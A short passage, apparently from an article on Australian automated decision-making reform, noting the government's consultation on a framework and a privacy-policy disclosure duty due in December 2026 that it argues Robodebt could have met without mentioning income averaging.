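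The government accepted the recommendations and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. The narrower duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026, but Robodebt could have met that duty with one sentence that didn't mention averaging.
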